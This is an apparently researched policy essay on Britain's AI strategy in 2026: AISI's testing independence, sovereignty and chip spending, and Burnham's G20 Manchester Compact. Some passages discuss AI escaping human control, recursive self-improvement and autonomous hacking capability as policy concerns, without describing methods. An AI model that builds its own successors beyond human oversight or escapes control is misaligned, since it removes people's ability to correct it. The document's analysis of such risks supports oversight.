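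Taxpayers fund AISI, so developers can't threaten its income, but they can stop giving it models to test, which would be nearly as bad. AISI doesn't seem timid, since it has reported gaps in every leading model's safeguards, but outsiders can't check what it chose not to publish.

Developers also lose something if a tester is too soft, because customers and governments will eventually ignore its verdicts. This incentive protects honest testing only while people can tell which testers are honest, since a developer would benefit most from a soft tester that everyone believed was strict.

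Some remedies are already under way. The proposed profession would give individual auditors a code of ethics to cite when a client pressures them. DSIT reports that AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have also tested secure enclaves, protected computing environments that let outsiders evaluate a model without exposing its secrets. These enclaves remove one legitimate reason for refusing evaluators access.

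A legal right to see models would stop developers from punishing AISI by withholding them, but ministers would still have reasons to hope for a mild report. The ministers who answer for AISI also want Anthropic to expand in London and may want to use Claude in public services.

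## Building British AI capacity as a source of influence

The American restrictions of 2026 strengthened an older demand for Britain to have more AI of its own. Politicians usually call this aim "AI sovereignty", meaning a country's ability to keep using and directing the AI it depends on when foreign companies or governments object. But people use the term for very different policies. Stanford University researchers quoted in the technology magazine iStart found governments using it for national language models, chip factories and rules about where companies store data.

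In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a summit in India that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best technology, according to NewsX's *U.S. Promotes AI Sovereignty, Adoption, And Exports At India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He was there to promote American AI exports. A British company using Fable 5 in early June would have met his definition until Washington's order ended its access.

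### What a country of Britain's size can achieve

A country that wants AI sovereignty could aim for any of these:

- Self-sufficiency: it makes its own chips and models and runs them in its own data centres.
- Control over critical uses: its hospitals, power grid and armed forces keep working if a foreign supplier cuts them off.
- Holding something others need: foreign governments and companies have a reason not to cut it off.

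Britain cannot be self-sufficient in AI, and probably no country can. The most advanced chips come from Taiwanese factories that use Dutch machines, so even the United States depends on other countries. Britain also lacks the money. Kamran Balayev, a former London mayoral candidate, notes on the website ConservativeHome that the United States has attracted roughly $471 billion of private AI investment since 2013, compared with Britain's $28 billion.

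Britain can keep control over critical uses of AI if it accepts some extra expense and some loss of quality. A hospital could run an open-weight model on servers owned by a British organisation. If the US government stopped American companies from serving foreigners, the hospital's system would keep working, with a model some months behind the best. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting, quoted in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*, calls this "operational sovereignty". He thinks it falls short of "strategic sovereignty" while foreign companies control the most capable models.

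British ministers have aimed to give the country something others need. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said in April 2026 that Britain should reduce its worst dependencies and become indispensable in some of the technologies that matter most, according to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. She ruled out trying to build everything alone. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* makes the same argument for countries in general, and suggests that a country could become indispensable through its data, energy, skilled people or regulatory standards as well as its products.

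The government hasn't explained which technologies it wants Britain to own and which it is content to buy. The Conservatives had a framework for this, "own-collaborate-access", but Labour has not mentioned it in any publication, as MPs on the Commons science committee complained in July 2026. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* reports that Starmer refused to publish a list of technologies that needed British investment because it would reveal the country's weaknesses to hostile states. That is a fair reason to keep some of the list secret, but the secrecy also leaves universities and companies guessing what the government wants them to build. ai@cam's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), from Cambridge University, concluded that Britain's approach was "not yet" preserving its ability to make its own choices about AI.

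### The Council for Science and Technology's letter

The Council for Science and Technology, an independent body that advises the government, warned Narayan in a letter that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" unless it acted urgently. The Council sent the letter in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026), so it was not a response to AISI's loss of access in September. The letter became public on 19 October, a week after Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models.

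The Council defines AI sovereignty as having enough influence over how people develop and use AI to meet Britain's goals, gain economic and public value, and stay resilient under pressure. It wants the government to survey Britain's AI capabilities, put one person in charge of sovereignty policy, and invest in skills, data and computing. Cyprus Mail reports that the advisers also recommended trying out AI systems in national security, health and education. They also said Britain should keep access to the best foreign models while building some capabilities at home.

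Narayan could be in charge, although his post spans two departments. The Council wants the government to explore a more expensive idea, a publicly governed British AI model for researchers, start-ups and public services. Donelan rejected something similar in 2024. HM Treasury's list of AI measures for the October Budget does not include the model.

A public model would be most useful as a fallback. It would probably not match the best American models, and researchers can already download strong open models from China, so few people abroad would need it. But a government department might not want to trust a Chinese model with sensitive work, and it would know exactly how the public model had been trained. A British model could also become valuable abroad if its developers trained it on data nobody else had, such as National Health Service (NHS) records.

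The start-up Cosine is developing another British model with government support. techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government* calls it "Britain's first sovereign frontier AI model". The article promotes Cosine's partnership with Telefónica Tech, part of a Spanish telecoms group, and gives no test results, so "frontier" may overstate the model's abilities. It sensibly advises departments to decide which uses need a sovereign model and to buy commercial models for the rest.

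### The £1.1 billion plan

The largest part of the sovereignty effort is about hardware. Journalists often call it the AI sovereignty plan, but its official name is the AI Hardware Plan, and Kendall published it on 8 June 2026, four days before the American export order. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) contains these main sums:

| Item | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI supercomputer, due in 2030 | £750m | Computing for researchers, start-ups and public services |
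| Venture fund run by Playground Global | Up to £150m | Investment in hardware companies based in Britain |
| Hardware innovation | £120m | Grants and prototypes, with at least £20m for a laboratory that tests new chips |
| Skills | £80m | Undergraduate bursaries and doctoral training in chip design and related subjects |
| Hardware security research | £18m | Chips that are harder to attack |

The items total £1.118 billion, and the supercomputer accounts for two-thirds of it. This machine is separate from the new supercomputer at Edinburgh, which also costs £750 million. The government had already announced £100 million of the supercomputer's chip purchases, and only £45 million of the £80 million for skills was new support, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*.

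The government will spend £400 million of the supercomputer's budget on specialised chips, including £150 million through an "advance market commitment", a binding promise to buy a product that doesn't yet exist commercially if it meets a specification agreed beforehand. The chips are for inference, which means running a model after its developers have trained it. A new company can show the promise to investors as evidence of a first customer, and taxpayers don't pay for chips that fail to meet the specification.

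The rest of the supercomputer will do less for British industry. It will combine new chips with "proven" ones, which will probably come mostly from American companies.

Ministers hope that Britain can win 5% of a world market for AI chips worth a trillion dollars a year in the early 2030s, or $50 billion (about £36 billion) a year. But a study that the government published on the same day put the revenue of Britain's whole semiconductor industry at £10.6 billion in 2024–25. With high growth, it expected about £17 billion in 2030, roughly half of what the 5% target would require from AI chips alone.

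The plan built on the Council for Science and Technology's *Building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* (2025), which made recommendations on skills, finance and access to infrastructure. The advice concerned chip design, which requires engineers and software more than large factories. *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions* (The News International, 2026) reports that, after Burnham took office, Narayan described the aim as building AI chips at home, and the new government combined chips, drones and AI in one industrial strategy. If "building" means manufacturing the most advanced chips in Britain, £1.1 billion is far too little, because a single leading-edge factory can cost more than £10 billion.

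### The Sovereign AI Fund and the 2026 Budget

The Sovereign AI Fund buys stakes in British AI companies. It has £500 million and gives priority to computing, according to the UK government. Companies it backs also get time on public supercomputers, which may be worth more to a young firm than the cash.

In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, added to the fund and announced other measures. HM Treasury lists them alongside the extra £120 million for AISI:

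| Measure | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | £100m for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats; £65m for surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| Vulnerability centre | £70m | Finding weaknesses in the software of critical infrastructure and businesses |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Cyber defence by AI agents, with £25m for British innovators |
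| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m | More investment, including in robotics and manufacturing |
| Research procurement scheme | £60m | Buying new AI for health and care, security and assurance |
| Local AI partnerships | £30m | Help for councils, businesses and workers to use AI |
| AI Economics Institute | £23m | Three years of research on jobs, growth and living standards |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18m | Training for chip designers |
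| AI Challenge Prize | £15m | Rewards for useful inventions, starting with health |

HM Treasury said the package would reduce Britain's dependence on other countries, but the biosecurity laboratory seems to increase it. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is putting in. The credits probably cost the companies much less than that to provide. If another export order stopped foreigners from using these models, the laboratory, which protects Britain from epidemics, could lose its main tools. This risk would be smaller if its scientists could switch to an open-weight model at short notice.

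The gift still benefits Britain, because the laboratory will get better models than Britain could build and both companies will have a stake in a British institution. But the companies can withdraw the credits, which gives them some influence over Britain too.

### What Britain could trade for access

Cavanaugh and Singer argue that companies such as Fractile and OLIX, which design AI chips, would give Britain something to offer the United States and China in return for their AI.

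Building AI capacity gives Britain influence only if foreigners need the British product and would struggle to replace it. The British government must also be able to control the product's sale and be willing to accept the consequences. The best British candidate is Arm, the Cambridge company whose designs are in most of the world's smartphones and many AI data centres.

Many powerful companies need Arm. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all based data centre processors on its technology. They could replace it with Intel's and AMD's processors, or with RISC-V, a free standard for chip design, but redesigning the chips and adapting the software would take years. Their existing licences mean they wouldn't immediately lose access to Arm's designs if Britain objected.

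Foreign ownership is a weakness. Japan's SoftBank kept about 90% of Arm when it listed the company in New York in 2023. Nvidia agreed to buy Arm in 2020 and gave up two years later, after American regulators sued to stop the deal and British and European regulators opened investigations. So Britain had some say over a sale between two foreign companies, though it wasn't the only government objecting.

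Exporters of sensitive chip technology need a licence from the British government, whoever owns the company, so Britain has more control than ownership alone would give it. In 2022 Arm reportedly withheld its most advanced server designs from the Chinese company Alibaba because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse permission. This is the kind of leverage Cavanaugh and Singer have in mind, but Britain was using it against China, alongside the United States.

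Britain would find it much harder to use Arm against the United States. Arm has large engineering teams in Texas and California, and SoftBank could move more of the work there. Washington could also retaliate by restricting chips, cloud services or models, and losing these would hurt Britain sooner than losing new Arm designs would hurt Nvidia. Arm is therefore less useful to Britain as a threat than as a contribution to joint controls, for which Britain could ask favours in return.

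The younger companies have less to trade. Fractile and OLIX have raised more than £320 million between them, a lot for start-ups, but no large customer yet depends on their chips. If they succeed, they will attract foreign buyers, as Graphcore did. Ministers can block takeovers that threaten national security, but doing so often would make investors warier of British start-ups. Playground Global, the Silicon Valley firm running the government-backed hardware fund, will also want to sell its stakes eventually, because that is how venture funds make money.

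Cavanaugh and Singer also count AI for science among Britain's strengths, but Isomorphic Labs gives Britain no leverage over the United States because it belongs to Alphabet.

NHS data may be a better asset than any of these companies. ai@cam counts Britain's experience with the NHS among the country's distinctive strengths. Drug developers want health records that cover a whole population, few countries have comparable ones, and the NHS, unlike a company, cannot be bought. To keep its leverage, Britain would have to let companies analyse the records on computers it controlled instead of giving them copies. Patients might refuse to let the government use their records as a bargaining chip.

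Leverage also conflicts with how Britain has gained influence so far. Testers around the world use Inspect because AISI gives it away, and Britain can't bargain with software that anyone can copy. Britain also wants chipmakers everywhere to adopt CHERI, a design partly developed at Cambridge University that builds protection against common software attacks into the processor, so it has good reason not to restrict it.

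AISI was able to test the first Mythos model even though Britain had no chip company to offer in exchange. Cavanaugh and Singer think the institute is a source of leverage in its own right, and that it and British industry strengthen each other. AISI's record supports the claim about leverage better than the one about industry.

### The armed forces

The military has particular reasons to worry about foreign AI, because an unreliable targeting system could kill people. techUK's *The UK’s defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* argues that a government has to rely on the seller's word if it cannot find out for itself how a system fails.

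The article recommends several ways to test military AI. Besides red-teaming a system, testers can try it in conditions that differ from its training data, for example by showing pictures of vehicles in snow to a system trained on pictures of vehicles in the desert. They can also compare its confidence with its accuracy. If a system is 90% confident in each of 100 identifications, about 90 should be right. If only 60 are, soldiers will trust it more than they should.

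These are close to AISI's own skills, so safety work can give Britain some control over a system it didn't build. A military that knows which tasks a foreign model fails at can avoid using it for them. Testing has to continue after purchase, because a supplier that runs the model on its own servers can change it with an update.

Testing can't keep a system running if the supplier withdraws it. To keep using it, the armed forces would need a copy on their own computers, the right to run it, and enough staff to maintain it. These measures would also protect them if an American government disliked a British operation. The Commons Defence Committee found in 2025 that the Ministry of Defence was delivering much less on AI than it had promised, so buying a foreign service may be the quickest way to get something that works.

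Secrecy is a separate worry, because the Cloud Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American cloud companies even if the servers are abroad. Ian Murray, then a technology minister, said in March 2026 that his department had made no central assessment of what this meant for British government data, according to Computer Weekly. Encryption reduces the risk if Britain holds the only keys, but a model usually can't summarise a document unless it is unencrypted.

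### Whether the plans could work

The sums are small compared with the industry they are meant to influence. European start-ups in AI computing, hardware and data centres raised €4.3 billion in 61 deals in 2025, according to Sifted's *UK announces new £1.1bn bet on AI infrastructure*. At the average of about €70 million a deal, the Sovereign AI Fund's original £500 million would pay for about eight rounds. Government orders may have more effect than investments. The £150 million commitment to buy inference chips equals almost half the total that Fractile and OLIX have raised, although foreign firms might win some of the orders.

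Money on this scale could give Britain a useful position in a specialised market but not a frontier developer. It would best suit a strategy of providing one or two things that others need. Spreading it across chips, robots, drones, drug discovery and a public language model could easily give Britain a small presence in each field without making it indispensable in any.

The government may also choose badly. It tried to build a national chip company in 1978, when it founded Inmos. Inmos designed an inventive processor, but the government sold the company in 1984, and it later passed to French and Italian owners. Yet Inmos trained many of the engineers who later made Bristol a centre of chip design, including one of Graphcore's founders.

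Ministers have reduced this risk by paying for results. The advance market commitment rewards chips that work, and the testing laboratory lets customers try them before buying. The Sovereign AI Fund has a harder job because it must judge companies before they have much to show.

*US Official Urges Nations Not To Re-Invent AI Stack* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports that a senior US official warned countries in June 2026 against spending heavily to reinvent technology that already exists. The United States would like those countries to buy American technology instead, but the warning has some merit, since a British copy of an American product would probably be worse and more expensive. Britain's hardware plan mostly avoids this problem by backing new kinds of chip, and the government says it won't try to replicate the whole supply chain.

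British products will still depend on foreign ones. Chang (2026) reports in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* that Stanford researchers found "sovereign" services from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI often repackage dependence on American technology. Buyers get more control over where their data is and which country's law applies, but not over the underlying technology. British chip designers also generally depend on American design software and Asian factories. The US government has already used its control of such software and of chipmaking equipment to stop foreign factories from making chips for China's Huawei.

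A British company that depends on American suppliers can still be a useful source of influence. Washington has used American chip designers as leverage even though they depend on Taiwanese factories. But America controls several chokepoints that it can use to respond to a threat. Britain would have at most one or two, so its industry would probably make an American restriction somewhat less likely but not impossible.

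### Safety diplomacy and the AI race

National programmes could make AI more dangerous if they speed up the competition that British diplomats are trying to calm. Kendall called AI hardware "a race Britain can win" and said the countries controlling it would "hold the keys to the future". Other governments could use the same words to justify moving faster. Balayev, who wants Britain to invest more, also warns that states falling behind might consider aggressive action to slow their rivals.

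Britain's contribution to the AI race is probably small. A £750 million supercomputer won't put much pressure on OpenAI or DeepSeek, and chips with better security should make AI safer. More efficient inference chips are harder to judge, because they would save electricity but also let companies run many more AI agents for the same money, including agents that do AI research.

A successful British developer might change British policy more than the AI race. France opposed strict rules for general-purpose models in 2023, when it had Mistral to protect. If the state owned shares in a British frontier company, ministers would be under similar pressure.

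### How the spending fits together

The plans of 2026 treat safety and industry as compatible. Healey announced money for both in the same Budget, arguing that people will invest in AI and use it only if the country can manage the risks. Some measures can serve both aims, because a contract won by a British company pays for protection and also helps the company grow. British firms can compete for £25 million of the cyber defence money, and the research procurement scheme will buy AI security and assurance as well as tools for health and care.

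Industry gets much more of the money than AISI. The hardware plan, the original Sovereign AI Fund, and the Budget's £138 million for the fund, procurement and chip training come to about £1.75 billion, nearly five times AISI's planned funding over four years. A large part of that total is for the supercomputer, which will also serve universities and public services. Closing AISI and giving its funding to industry would increase the industrial total by about a fifth, but Britain would lose the institution that has so far got it the most access.

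The plans would create one new conflict of interest if the Sovereign AI Fund invested in a frontier company, because the government would stand to profit from a developer whose models it was testing and might one day regulate. American developers could reasonably ask who else in Whitehall would see what AISI learned about their unreleased models. To keep their trust, the government would need to stop AISI's findings from reaching the officials who manage its investments.

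## The G20 plan as a test of influence without a frontier industry

Andy Burnham wants the world's largest economies to agree in November 2027 on how to keep advanced AI under human control. British industry will not gain much bargaining power before then, so his plan is a fairly direct test of the premise that a country without a strong AI industry cannot shape international norms.

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its members, which include the United States and China, produce 85% of the world's economic output, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*. The group can't compel anyone, but national governments cite its wording when they act at home (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*).

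### The Manchester Compact

Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a single set of global principles and standards for AI, according to diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that just before the assembly he told journalists that Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China, and AISI's expertise, could make it an "honest broker".

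On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact and outlined some of its content to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the MPs who chair the other Commons committees. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* sets out the proposed compact's four principles, which the table compares with what already happens.

| Principle | What it asks for | Present position |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Nobody can yet show that this will hold for much stronger systems |
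| Openness | Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly | California requires incident reports from large developers; Britain does not |
| Independent checks | Outside experts can check how developers manage risks | The EU has legal powers to inspect models; AISI needs consent |
| Public benefit | AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Few governments would disagree |

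A government could turn openness and independent checks into legal duties fairly easily. Control, which Burnham calls the core principle, is much harder to write into a rule because developers don't know how to prove they have it.

Burnham's main evidence was *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. They wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were highly uncertain about what would happen, but knew of no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

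AISI had earlier found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026. If it stayed at five months, AI could complete tasks about five times as long by the time leaders met in Manchester.

The plan came together in a hurry. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises a Politico analysis, reports that Burnham and his team were still working on the principles the weekend before the hearing. It also reports that Burnham had asked AISI to set out its gravest concerns in time for the hearing, so the letter is better evidence of what AISI fears most than of what it thinks most likely. Tim Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer who chairs Parliament's cross-party group on AI, said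 the principles needed much more work. An unnamed Labour MP called the approach chaotic and said neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20.

The technical standards should supply some of the missing detail. The timetable is as follows:

- December 2026, before the Miami summit: AISI publishes details of proposed international standards for discussion.
- December 2026: Burnham takes over the G20 presidency from Trump in Miami. British officials plan to raise the principles privately. They expect no separate session on AI at a summit that the war in Ukraine will probably dominate.
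- December or January, and again in March 2027: "sherpas", the officials who negotiate for their leaders, work out roughly what the summit will try to agree.
- 27 and 28 November 2027: leaders meet in Manchester.

Some in government want to begin with standards that AI companies could largely police themselves and leave any formal agreement on regulation until later. Even these standards may not be ready in time. Andrew Strait, who led AISI's work on societal resilience until August, did not expect fully formed standards, because they take years to develop. To be useful, a standard on openness would have to define an incident, set a deadline for reporting it and specify who receives the report. Burnham hopes to have the compact in November 2027, but he has admitted that this would be too late to agree on safeguards.

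### What an honest broker needs

A broker helps rivals reach an agreement that neither could easily propose to the other. It needs both sides' trust and enough understanding of the subject to suggest workable terms, and it should have little to gain from those terms. Norway had no territory at stake when it hosted the secret talks between Israelis and Palestinians in 1993 that led to the Oslo Accords.

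Britain's weak industry is useful here because the country has no frontier company of its own to protect. If Washington proposed a limit on the most powerful models, Chinese officials might suspect a plan to hold back DeepSeek, and American officials would be just as suspicious of a Chinese proposal. In AP's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI made a similar point about the King's meetings with AI companies. He thought they were possible partly because Britain isn't competing with the two leading countries.

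AISI gives Britain the technical knowledge, and it could also verify agreements in a way that diplomats can't. If two developers each promised to keep a model below some limit, AISI might be able to check that both had kept their promise without revealing either's technology to the other.

But trust is harder to win. On the day of Burnham's UN speech, Britain announced a partnership with the American military on AI (The Business Times, *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*). British forces will continue to rely on American technology, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, has called for cooperation with China on AI because a model released in one country can be a risk to all of them. In the same speech she described Beijing as a security risk, according to Magyar Nemzet's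 *A mesterséges intelligencia jelentette veszély valós* (2026). Chinese officials have good reason to see Britain as an American ally that is willing to talk, which is useful, but not as neutral.

The historical comparisons are less encouraging than they seem. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a Guardian journalist who likened Burnham's ambitions to Harold Macmillan's role between Kennedy and Khrushchev, and to Gordon Brown's in the 2008 financial crisis. Macmillan's Britain had nuclear weapons and was one of the three original parties to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. When Brown hosted the G20 in 2009, London was one of the world's two largest financial centres. In both cases Britain was a major participant in the activity it wanted to control. In 2009 the American government also wanted an agreement and was willing to set up a new international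 body, the Financial Stability Board.

Britain's lack of a frontier industry makes it a more acceptable host but leaves it with less to bargain with. Burnham can't offer to restrain British frontier models in exchange for restraint from the Americans and the Chinese.

### What Washington and Beijing want

In September 2026 a White House official said that the United States would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Stan observes that Washington wanted to prevent anyone from setting up an organisation that could write rules, rather than propose rules it preferred. Canada signalled that it would argue for more attention to trust and safety.

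Trump has also rejected the reasoning behind the compact. He has called warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence a "HOAX", though Burnham says Trump acknowledges some risks. Mint reports that Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown that could let China gain ground.

The Manchester Compact might still survive these objections, because each government could apply its principles through its own agencies, without a new international body. Parts of the compact also resemble American policy. Trump's administration has already asked companies to submit models for testing, and its AI task force wants developers to report security incidents. Washington seems more opposed to giving foreigners a say over American companies than to testing itself, as the dispute over AISI's access suggested. It might therefore accept independent checks as long as American officials carried them out. Burnham would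 then have an agreement that gave AISI no more right to see a model than it has now.

China says it wants more international cooperation, though on its own terms. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping promised to work with countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that observers see it as a rival to American-led efforts. China has founded the kind of institution that Washington doesn't want the G20 to create. A compact without an institution is an obvious compromise, but Beijing may prefer to put its effort into an organisation it has more control over.

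Xi also warned governments against stretching national security to put their own interests first. He was probably thinking partly of American restrictions on chip exports, and China could ask for these to be relaxed in return for its signature. Britain couldn't grant that, since the most important controls are American. Some developers want the opposite, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours tighter limits on China's access to chips, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

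Independent checks would be awkward for China too, because its developers would have to show unreleased models to outsiders. The problem is smaller for the many Chinese models whose weights are public.

Burnham himself is not very confident. Hornung reports in *Burnham* that when The Economist asked him whether Britain could bring the two countries together on supervising AI, he said it "feels challenging". Russia could also cause trouble, because it is a member of the G20, which normally works by consensus. British sanctions will keep Vladimir Putin away from Manchester, but Russia could send someone else and object to the text.

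A determined G20 host can sometimes secure an agreement without every member. At Johannesburg in 2025, leaders adopted a declaration even though the United States boycotted the summit. But going ahead without the United States would not suit a compact on frontier AI, because most frontier developers are American.

### International agreement before domestic law

Burnham wants countries to agree on common principles before Britain legislates further on frontier AI. This order has some advantages. A developer that dislikes a British rule can leave the British market, but it has nowhere better to go if every large economy has the same rule. A British law passed in early 2027 might also need rewriting after the summit, and could start a dispute with the US government in the year when Britain most needs American cooperation.

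The plan's main disadvantage is that Britain will be asking other governments to support independent checks that its own law doesn't require. If the Manchester summit fails, Britain will have waited another year without getting an agreement or a law. Stuart Harvey, the chief executive of a data company, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

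The protection of the ozone layer is a precedent for adopting domestic rules before seeking a global agreement. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It later pressed other countries to limit CFCs, which they agreed to do in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Its own rules made it a more convincing advocate, and American chemical companies had a reason to want foreign competitors to face similar limits. The comparison is imperfect because the United States was the largest producer of CFCs. A British law would bind the same American developers that California already regulates, so it would add less pressure for a global agreement.

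Britain could begin with a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents. In October Narayan said the government was considering how to make them do so, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Such a law would put one of Burnham's principles into practice before he asked others to adopt it. Large developers already have to report critical incidents in California, so the extra cost should be low.

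The government does intend to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which 10 Downing Street says will require essential services such as hospitals and power companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital would have to report a serious attack by an AI system, but the bill's listed measures include no matching duty on the company that built the system.

### Pressure from developers and from attacks

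The companies that would have to follow the compact are asking for something like it. Amodei published proposals for legislation in November, including audits, independent evaluators and ways to manage the pace of frontier development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Hours after he presented his ideas on pacing, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its model crossed one of these limits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

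OpenAI's reason is mostly about competition. In the autumn, it stopped training its most capable models so that it could work on safety, and it lost time without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Shared rules would keep a careful company from falling behind a careless one.

A broker can help with this sort of problem, since each company's caution depends on believing that the others are cautious too. The companies would need a reliable way to check this. OpenAI suggests setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist admits that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures. A tester with access to several companies' models could check more reliably,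 and AISI is one of the few bodies that might be given this role.

A company risks little by calling for regulation while the American president opposes it. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce its limits and what governments should do. On 4 December, representatives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies came to Buckingham Palace for the launch of the King's Dumfries House Principles. These state that developers and deployers of AI should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but The National notes that the principles are not designed to shape future regulation.

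If Chatham House was right that global rules may have to wait for a crisis, cyberattacks may put more pressure on governments than the companies do. In late November one forced services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham told MPs that AI tools seemed to have enabled it, and that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. He gave no breakdown, and part of the rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

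A crisis doesn't always make governments cooperate. In June, when American officials thought Fable 5's safeguards were too weak, they shut out foreigners, including allies. Cyberattacks are also a different problem from AI that escapes human control. Governments could agree to share warnings about criminals who use AI and still refuse to limit the systems their own companies are building.

### A coalition of middle powers

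If the United States or China refuses, Britain could seek an agreement among willing countries. One senior figure familiar with the government's discussions told Politico that Britain needed almost a "coalition of the willing", the name of the group of countries supporting Ukraine. That group has been working for nearly two years on security arrangements that are not yet in place.

Other middle powers have already started to coordinate. On 21 September, 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models. Norway and Finland led the group, which included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Chatham House noted Britain's absence and argued that Britain could strengthen its position by driving this coordination and taking the lead on AI security.

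Britain has since made its own agreements. In October it renewed a partnership with Canada, with plans for coordinated evaluations, staff exchanges and work on technical standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). In November it agreed to explore joint work with Norway on testing, computing and new chips, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway has plenty of clean electricity, which Britain lacks.

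A coalition's strongest leverage would be access to its customers. The EU, Britain, Canada, Australia and Norway have nearly 600 million people between them. If they all refused to buy models that no independent expert had checked, few developers could ignore them. But the EU would account for three-quarters of those people and Britain for only about 12%, so the coalition's rules would probably be closer to the EU's than to Britain's.

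Members could also withhold technology. ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need. The Netherlands would lose a lot of business if it used them as a bargaining tool, and the proposal for tighter controls on China has already met opposition there. Britain could contribute by withholding Arm's chip designs.

Testing results and warnings about attacks are easier to share, and countries without an institute like AISI would value them. Withholding them from a country that refused to join would make less sense, because an attack on one country's banks or software suppliers can quickly spread to others. The Montreal Protocol created a better incentive by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

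The members would also have trouble staying together under American pressure. Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Brookings, a Washington think tank, sees this as the default for middle powers that haven't built their own framework. Countries that depend on American models and chips, as Britain does, would be reluctant to restrict American companies.

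Leading such a coalition would also make it harder for Britain to act as a broker. It can't easily claim to be neutral between Washington and Beijing while organising other countries to put pressure on both.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) argues that Britain can use the G20 to lead on preventing loss of control of AI, but needs the support of the United States and China. This fits its October advice if the coalition's purpose is to bring those two countries in. By themselves, the middle powers could test open models, strengthen their defences and warn each other of attacks, but they could not stop a laboratory in California or Hangzhou from training a system that improves itself.

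### Outcomes in 2027

Several results are possible by the end of 2027, and they would not all count equally for or against the critics.

| Outcome | Bearing on the argument |
|---|---|
| The United States and China accept duties that outsiders can check, largely as AISI drafted them | Strong evidence against the critics |
| Both sign broad principles without any duties | Weak evidence either way, since Britain achieved this at Bletchley in 2023 |
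| Washington signs after rewriting the standards to suit American agencies and companies | Supports the critics |
| Developers adopt AISI's standards although governments fail to agree | Counts against the critics, but only for voluntary norms |
| Middle powers agree, and the EU enforces the result | Suggests that influence comes from customers more than from AI companies |
| Allies with stronger AI or chip industries win American concessions that Britain can't get | Strong support for the critics |

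The broad declaration seems the most likely of these, because it requires the least of everyone. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, name two main risks for global AI governance: hollowness, and fragmentation, in which the G7 and China lead competing systems with different standards. A declaration signed by both the United States and China could reduce the appearance of fragmentation and still be hollow. The best sign that it had substance would be a developer delaying or changing a model to meet its requirements.

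A failed summit would not by itself prove the critics right. They would also have to show that a stronger British AI industry would have changed the outcome, and the Trump administration has resisted AI rules from governments with more to bargain with. France, which has Mistral, could not get the United States to sign the Paris declaration in 2025. If the United States refuses everyone in 2027, American politics will explain the result better than the weakness of British industry.

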